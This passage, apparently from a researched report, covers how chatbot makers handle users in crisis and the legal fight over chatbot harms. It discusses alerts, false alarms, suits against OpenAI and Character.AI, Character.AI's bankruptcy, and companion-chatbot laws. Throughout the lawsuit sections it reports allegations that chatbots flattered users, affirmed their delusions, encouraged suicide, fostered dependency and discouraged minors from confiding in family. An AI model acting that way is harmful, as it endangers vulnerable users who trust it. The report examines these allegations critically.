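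These are also allegations, but a court could test the one about alerts fairly easily by opening a teenager's account, typing the messages and seeing whether the parent gets an alert. A parent who relies on an alert that never comes may be worse off than one who was promised nothing, because she has stopped checking for herself.

### What makers do when they detect danger

Companies usually start with automated classifiers that search conversations for signs of danger. What follows depends on who is at risk. OpenAI set out most of its approach in August and September 2025:

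| What the system detects | What OpenAI says it does |
|---|---|
| A user may be planning to harm someone else | Sends the conversation to trained human reviewers, who can ban the account |
| Reviewers see an imminent and credible threat to others | Notifies the police |
| A teenager with a linked account may be in acute distress | Has a person review it and alerts the parents, and may contact emergency services if it can't reach them and a life is in danger |
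| An adult may be suicidal | Directs the user to a crisis line and, if the user has chosen a trusted contact, may alert that person |

In 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, because ChatGPT conversations are so private. Anthropic's Claude app uses a classifier to detect possible suicide risk, then shows the user where to find help. A user who is given a crisis number can still decide whether to involve anyone else, but alerting others takes away some or all of that choice.

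A reviewer has less to go on than a therapist, who knows her patient and can ask him at the next session whether he still has the gun. The reviewer sees only the transcript of a stranger who may be writing fiction, and usually has to decide without speaking to him.

The companies also write these rules themselves. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that only those who profit from the technology examine the companies' safety systems. Marple wants the law to require companies to report violent threats. A legal standard would at least make it possible to tell whether a company had followed it.

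### The case against alerts

False alarms are the most predictable problem, because so few users are dangerous. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning a serious attack. Its classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. That produces about 100,000 false alarms, so about one flagged user in 1,100 is planning an attack. If human reviewers then clear 99% of the false alarms and keep 81 of the 90 real cases, the company sends the police about 1,080 names, and about 13 in 14 of those people were not planning an attack.

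The numbers are invented, but any detector has this problem when it looks for something very rare. Whether the result is acceptable depends on how police respond. A chance to stop 81 attacks might justify a thousand short visits from a tactful officer, but not a thousand armed raids, some of which could end in a death. Police in some countries might also be more interested in a user's politics or sexuality than in the threat.

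A company has to scan everyone's conversations to find the few. Machines do most of the reading, but the manager might still feel differently about typing at one in the morning if he knew that a sentence could lead a stranger to read what he wrote. Alerts to parents raise a similar problem. The teenager who confides in a chatbot about his father's drinking may have chosen it because it would not tell his father, and an alert could put him in more danger if the father is violent.

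People may also stop confiding, or leave out important details. Therapists raised this objection to Tarasoff, and some evidence supports it. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they adopted duty-to-warn rules, and estimated in 2014 that a mandatory duty raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have avoided treatment or kept quiet, or therapists may have turned dangerous patients away. States that adopt a duty to warn may differ in other ways too, so the estimate is far from conclusive, but it raises the possibility that the duty leads to some deaths.

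The effect could be larger or smaller with chatbots. Many users don't read privacy policies, so a new rule might not change what they type. But a user who worries about privacy can switch within minutes to another company's chatbot or run an open model on a home computer, where nobody else will see a threat they type.

These objections are weakest in a case like the alleged stalker's, where the victim is identifiable and can ask for help, and the company can cut off the user's access. They are strongest for an adult who mentions suicidal thoughts, has threatened nobody and might never mention them again if the police came to the door. In that case, alerting a contact the person chose in advance seems much better than sending the police. Mass shootings are the hardest case, because a duty limited to identifiable victims would miss many of them, and a broader duty would report many more harmless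 people to the police.

Companies could make this choice easier by publishing how many conversations they flag, how many human reviewers read, how many they refer to the police, and what the police find. Researchers could tell some volunteers, truthfully, that a distressing message may lead to an alert, and give others a chatbot with no alerts. They could then compare what each group confides over several weeks. Without such figures, a company can't show that its policy saves more people than it harms, whether it stays silent or calls the police.

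## How courts and legislators are assigning responsibility

American families who blame a chatbot for a death or a breakdown mostly sue under law that courts developed for physical products and false advertising. Their lawyers have to argue that a conversation is a defective product, or that the company sold the chatbot dishonestly. Lawmakers have started to write rules for chatbots themselves, but these mainly protect children and users of companion apps, while most people who confide in a chatbot are adults using a general assistant.

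### What plaintiffs have to prove

Most of the suits combine several of the same four claims. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes these claims as traditional theories applied to a new technology.

| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show | An example involving a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The design was unreasonably dangerous and caused the injury, even if the maker was careful | Training made the chatbot agree with a user's delusions |
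| Failure to warn | The maker knew or should have known of a danger and didn't tell users | Nobody told users that safeguards can weaken in long conversations |
| Negligence | The company took less care than a reasonable company would have | It released a model without testing it on people in crisis |
| Consumer deception | The company misled customers about what they were getting | It told parents the product was safe for teenagers when it had reason to doubt this |

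California courts, which are hearing most of the private suits against OpenAI, have two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. It fails the second if its dangers outweigh its benefits, taking into account whether a safer design was feasible. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the dangers.

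OpenAI published evidence about safer designs in the test results for its October 2025 update. The early suits concern an older model, GPT-4o, but a jury might still infer that the company could have done better sooner. California doesn't let plaintiffs use a later improvement to prove negligence, because that would discourage companies from making them. The state's Supreme Court held in 1974 that this rule doesn't apply to strict liability, so plaintiffs have a good reason to plead a design defect as well as negligence.

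National Law Review points out that plaintiffs may find it hard to describe a safer design because they can't identify a faulty line of code. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a generative model chooses one word over another. But a plaintiff can describe a safer design by how a company would train it and how often it would fail. Ibrahim and colleagues compared models this way when they trained the same ones to be warm or cold and counted the mistakes.

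### Simulated compassion as a defect

In November 2025, lawyers asked a California court to coordinate eight suits against OpenAI. Their memorandum, attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), lists features that the lawyers say made users dependent on ChatGPT. These include flattery, round-the-clock availability, a memory that stored intimate details, and "anthropomorphic mannerisms calibrated to convey human-like empathy".

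Another complaint in the same memorandum is ChatGPT's "lack of empathy". The two complaints are compatible if the defect is the gap between what the chatbot expresses and what it can do. A chatbot that sounds like a confidant encourages people to rely on it in a crisis, which makes it more dangerous if it fails to recognize one. A cold chatbot that missed the same signs might do less harm because fewer people would trust it.

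A plaintiff who objected only to the chatbot's warmth would have a harder case. OpenAI could call users to testify that the warmth comforted them, and could cite the British trial that detected no effect of friendlier chatbots on people's emotional health. The evidence that training for warmth can make models more sycophantic is more useful to plaintiffs, but neither kind of study shows what happened to a particular person.

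Eight states, including Arizona, sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. All eight cite the mimicry of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to build dependency, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports Arizona's allegation that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to simulate compassion and prolong conversations, including with minors. Arizona also alleges that the chatbot encouraged minors to disclose personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their families.

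This resembles the philosophers' deception argument, but the states mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading people about safety, so they don't have to prove that any user believed ChatGPT cared.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading ruling on these claims came in a case against Character.AI, a companion app. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the company in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The company argued that its chatbot was a service and its words were protected speech. In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead.

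Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. A federal appeals court drew a similar line in 1991, when it ruled against two people who became seriously ill after using an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which pilots use as instruments.

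A missing age check is clearly a matter of design. Sycophancy is harder to classify because it comes from training but appears only in what the chatbot writes. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, may run into this problem. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, his father says that ChatGPT led the boy to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer, and that it brought up "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" 32 times in three sessions. OpenAI could answer that the suit is about philosophical ideas. The family's lawyers would do better to argue that a well-designed product would have detected how those ideas were affecting him.

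Conway accepted that Character.AI could rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive information, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. Character.AI's argument has some support. People have an interest in reading ideas wherever they come from, and in 1988 a California court rejected a suit by parents who blamed their son's suicide on an Ozzy Osbourne song. But unlike a song, which is the same for everyone who hears it, a chatbot writes to one person and may do so just after that person has said they want to die. Even if a chatbot's replies are speech, it is much harder to describe age checks and crisis alerts as speech.

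In July 2025 Conway refused to let the company appeal immediately. Character.AI and Google, which had rehired the app's founders, then agreed in principle to settle several suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report published by Egypt Independent, counts five settled cases, including Garcia's. No jury heard her evidence and no appeals court reviewed the ruling, so other judges are free to disagree with it.

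Courts may well disagree about whether chatbots are products, because they have already disagreed about social media. According to National Law Review, a California judge found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product", while a federal judge considered each feature separately. In the San Francisco proceedings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service".

### Section 230 and the problem of causation

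Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most civil claims over what other people publish on them. It has protected social media companies well but suits chatbots poorly, because it covers information from "another information content provider" and defines a provider as anyone responsible even in part for creating the information. OpenAI trained the model that wrote ChatGPT's replies, so it is hard to argue that someone else created them. Character.AI had a somewhat better argument because its users write the characters, but the company's model still writes the characters' replies.

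Causation is likely to be a much bigger obstacle. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the causal chain between a defendant's conduct and the death. They make exceptions, for instance where the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide. The plaintiff must also show that the chatbot more likely than not contributed to the death.

Statistics alone would rarely be enough to show that a chatbot probably caused a particular suicide attempt. Suppose a good study found that heavy chatbot use made people 1.5 times as likely to attempt suicide. Of every 150 attempts by heavy users, 100 would have happened anyway, so the chance that the chatbot caused any particular attempt would be one in three. The risk would have to more than double before that chance passed one half. Plaintiffs therefore depend on transcripts of the conversations.

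### Raine v. OpenAI and the defence of misuse

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide that April. They allege that he first used ChatGPT for homework, then began confiding in it, and that it encouraged and helped him to plan his death. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that the company responded in November that the boy's misuse of the platform had caused his actions. OpenAI said he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

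Those referrals help both sides. They are evidence that the safeguards worked at least some of the time, but they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected danger over several months and that the company had designed it to continue the conversations.

In California, misuse completely defeats a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. Otherwise, a jury can assign part of the fault to the user and reduce the damages proportionally. If it assigned the user 30% of the fault, a $10 million award would become $7 million. OpenAI's estimate of how many users write about suicidal plans makes such conversations look entirely foreseeable. But the company published that figure six months after Adam died, so his parents have to show what it knew or should have known before his death.

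### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that 12 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', proceed together in San Francisco. One judge will manage the exchange of evidence and rule on questions the cases share. OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and the bank representing another victim's estate opposed it. The order does not include their reasons, but a family that sued early may lose time waiting for later cases to catch up.

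*Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, calls the order a significant procedural development. The order put the cases on hold until a trial judge took over and blocked further challenges to the pleadings in the meantime. It did not address whether ChatGPT is a product or whether it harmed anyone.

The number of lawsuits has grown quickly. In July, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that about two dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft could become 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Four more plaintiffs, including Habib's family, sued on 14 October, and Tech Justice Law expects their cases to join the rest. On 1 December, KQED reported that the families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

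Many of the people in these cases were adults. Zane Shamblin, whose parents blame ChatGPT for his mental illness and suicide, was 23 (McGuireWoods, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025). Three of the original plaintiffs are suing over harm to themselves. In a later suit, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). A Florida pastor alleges that bad advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay medical care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). His complaint illustrates how a sympathetic tone might make wrong information more dangerous.

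### Two suits over the Soelberg deaths

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The executor of her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and that suit is now one of the coordinated cases. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court.

OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the second case because of the first, but he refused on 13 April 2026. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that he reasoned the chatbot might have contributed to one death and not the other. His ruling lets both cases continue but doesn't decide whether OpenAI is liable in either.

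The misuse defence applies differently to the two estates. OpenAI can argue that Soelberg chose to use ChatGPT as he did. His mother was not the user, so that argument doesn't apply to her, but OpenAI can still argue that her son was mostly to blame. The claim that OpenAI had a duty to warn potential victims appears in a separate line of cases, such as the Florida State University suit.

### The states' suits

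Kentucky was the first state to sue over chatbot harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). In the complaint, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) accuses Character.AI and its founders of marketing a dangerous app as harmless entertainment. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October, and Oregon in November.

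The eight October suits share lawyers and long passages of text, but each is in its own state's courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the suits allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, and kept up a façade with measures such as an age rating of 12 or 13 for its app and an unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. The alleged harms include some unrelated to confiding, such as bad tax advice and computer crimes committed by AI agents. OpenAI points to its safeguards and says it continues to strengthen them.

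A state suing over deception doesn't generally have to prove that ChatGPT caused anyone's death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. It can also ask a court to order changes that protect future users. But the fines usually go to the state, and the claim depends on what the company said, so a company that had promised less would face less liability even if its chatbot were just as dangerous.

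### When the company can't pay

Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 allows a company to keep operating while a court supervises its reorganization or sale. The company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to filings quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The lawsuits were clearly not the only cause, since figures relayed by Bot Mutiny show that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

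*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the platform, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. The court has scheduled a hearing on both deals for 7 and 8 December. If it approves them, Character.ai expects to complete them around the end of the year.

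Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. If the court agrees, the new owner will generally not be liable for what the chatbot wrote before the sale. Bankruptcy also automatically halts most private suits against the company. Families can file claims against the money from the sale, but secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy will normally be paid first.

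Suppose, using partly invented figures, that the two deals bring in $52 million and those earlier claims take $12 million. If the other creditors are owed $200 million, each of them gets 20 cents on the dollar, so a family with a valid $5 million claim receives $1 million. Insurance might add something. Families who settled are paid at the same rate for anything the company still owed them when it filed.

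Plaintiffs can still pursue other defendants. Gibbs Mura's *Character.AI Charged With Teen Mental Health Harm in Lawsuit* describes a suit from August 2026 that also names Google and the two founders. The company's bankruptcy doesn't ordinarily protect them, and in 2024 the Supreme Court limited bankruptcy courts' power to release such third parties without the claimants' consent. But plaintiffs have to show that Google or the founders were themselves at fault. States can usually continue enforcement cases during a bankruptcy, though they can't simply collect the fines.

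The sale also includes what users confided in their chats. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of user data. The company now says it will not transfer under-18s' accounts or data to the buyer. Adults' chat histories will be transferred so that those users can keep using the app. Someone who told a character about her marriage in 2024 may soon find that a company she did not choose has that conversation.

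### Laws for companion apps and AI therapy

In lawsuits, courts assign responsibility after someone has been harmed. Several states now impose duties on companies before harm occurs, though they differ in whom they hold responsible.

| Law | Who is answerable | For what | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Having a protocol against suicidal content, referring users to crisis services, extra protections for known minors | Anyone injured by a violation, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
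| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | Operators of AI companions | Making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help, reminding users that they aren't talking to a human | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
| Illinois's therapy law, in force since August 2025 | Anyone who offers therapy, and licensed therapists who use AI | Keeping therapy in the hands of licensed people | A state department, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation |

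SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives humanlike replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must publish their suicide protocol, and from July 2027 they must report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. When they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images.

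New York's definition depends more on design. It covers systems that simulate a lasting relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. The state requires reminders for adults as well as children, at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, but there is little reason to expect them to change how people confide.

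Illinois took the strictest approach. Therapy may be offered through AI there only if a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for notes and scheduling, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. Religious counselling, peer support and self-help material are exempt if they aren't presented as therapy. The law makes a named professional responsible, as Weizenbaum might have wanted, but it also makes it difficult to offer a therapy chatbot like Therabot, even with clinicians supervising.

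California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, also bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Such autonomous harm was the worry behind Matthias's responsibility gap. A company can still use other defences, such as disputing causation or arguing that nobody could have foreseen the harm. This seems about right. A developer should not escape blame just because training produced behaviour that nobody wrote, but it may deserve less blame if careful testing would have missed that behaviour.

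Congress could go further with two federal bills from the autumn of 2025. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law, which would end the argument over whether these systems are products or services. The GUARD Act, as introduced, would ban AI companions for minors, require companies to check users' ages and make it a crime to provide chatbots that encourage minors to kill themselves. Adults would have to identify themselves before confiding in a chatbot, so the bill would protect children partly by reducing adults' privacy.

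### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union has rules about both conduct and compensation. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited systems that manipulate people, or exploit their age, disability or social or economic situation, in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The list of vulnerabilities doesn't include grief or loneliness, though a court might count isolation as a social situation. Since August 2026, companies have also had to tell people when they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.

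Compensation will depend largely on the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product even when people use it online, so calling ChatGPT a software-based service would not help OpenAI there. It covers medically recognized psychological harm as well as physical injury. If the technology makes it excessively hard to prove a defect or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume either one once the claimant shows it is likely. But the directive's introduction says that information is not a product, so European courts may have to consider Conway's distinction between a design and the ideas it expresses.

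Britain's Online Safety Act was mainly about search engines and content that users share with one another, so a chatbot that only talks to its user could fall outside it. The government said in February 2026 that it would require all chatbot providers to follow the Act's rules on illegal content. Because encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, those rules would cover a reply encouraging it, but not a kind reply with no question about the user's safety.

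China's internet regulator proposed much more intrusive rules in December 2025. Its draft would prohibit companies from designing humanlike chatbots to replace social contact or create dependence. Providers would have to watch users for signs of distress and addiction, and remind them to pause after two hours. If a user explicitly talked about suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Of these approaches, only this one would require companies to be ready to act on what users tell them, as people expect a confidant to be. It would also require the closest surveillance of what users confide, in a country where the authorities already monitor a great deal.

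### What remains uncovered for adults

If the warehouse manager lived in New York, the state's companion law might not apply to his conversation. It excludes systems that companies primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and a company could argue that its general assistant is one of these. California's definition fits better because it depends on what the chatbot can do. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service and productivity, but his assistant evidently does more than write rotas. No rule written for therapists would help him, because the company never offered him therapy.

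Even where a companion law applies, it may not have required a better reply to the manager. SB 243 requires a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or talks of self-harm. The manager wrote that he felt hopeless. A friend would ask about that, but it doesn't clearly trigger the duty to refer him. A company can comply by detecting certain statements and showing a phone number, without making its chatbot any better at judging what a person means.

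He couldn't sue if he woke up feeling better, because he would have no injury. If he had died, his family would have to show that a question the chatbot failed to ask would have saved him. That is harder than proving that a chatbot encouraged someone, which is what most current suits allege. Carol would have no realistic claim against a company whose chatbot contributed to her break with her sister, because the law rarely compensates people for damaged relationships, and she sent the message herself. A user who gradually came to depend on a chatbot would also struggle to win a claim unless she could prove a recognized illness and trace it to the product.

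None of the American laws described here holds makers of general assistants to the duty of loyalty that supporters of the fiduciary view want. The companion chatbot laws also don't require operators to carry insurance, so users harmed by a breach of duty may recover little if a company like Character.AI runs out of money.

Legislators could close part of the gap by basing a company's duties on what happens in the conversation rather than on the type of product. If a company's systems indicated that a user was in serious distress, the company would owe that user a reasonable response, whether the setting was a companion app or a shift-scheduling program. The duty would also need to cover what a competent company should have noticed, as the Tarasoff rule does for therapists.
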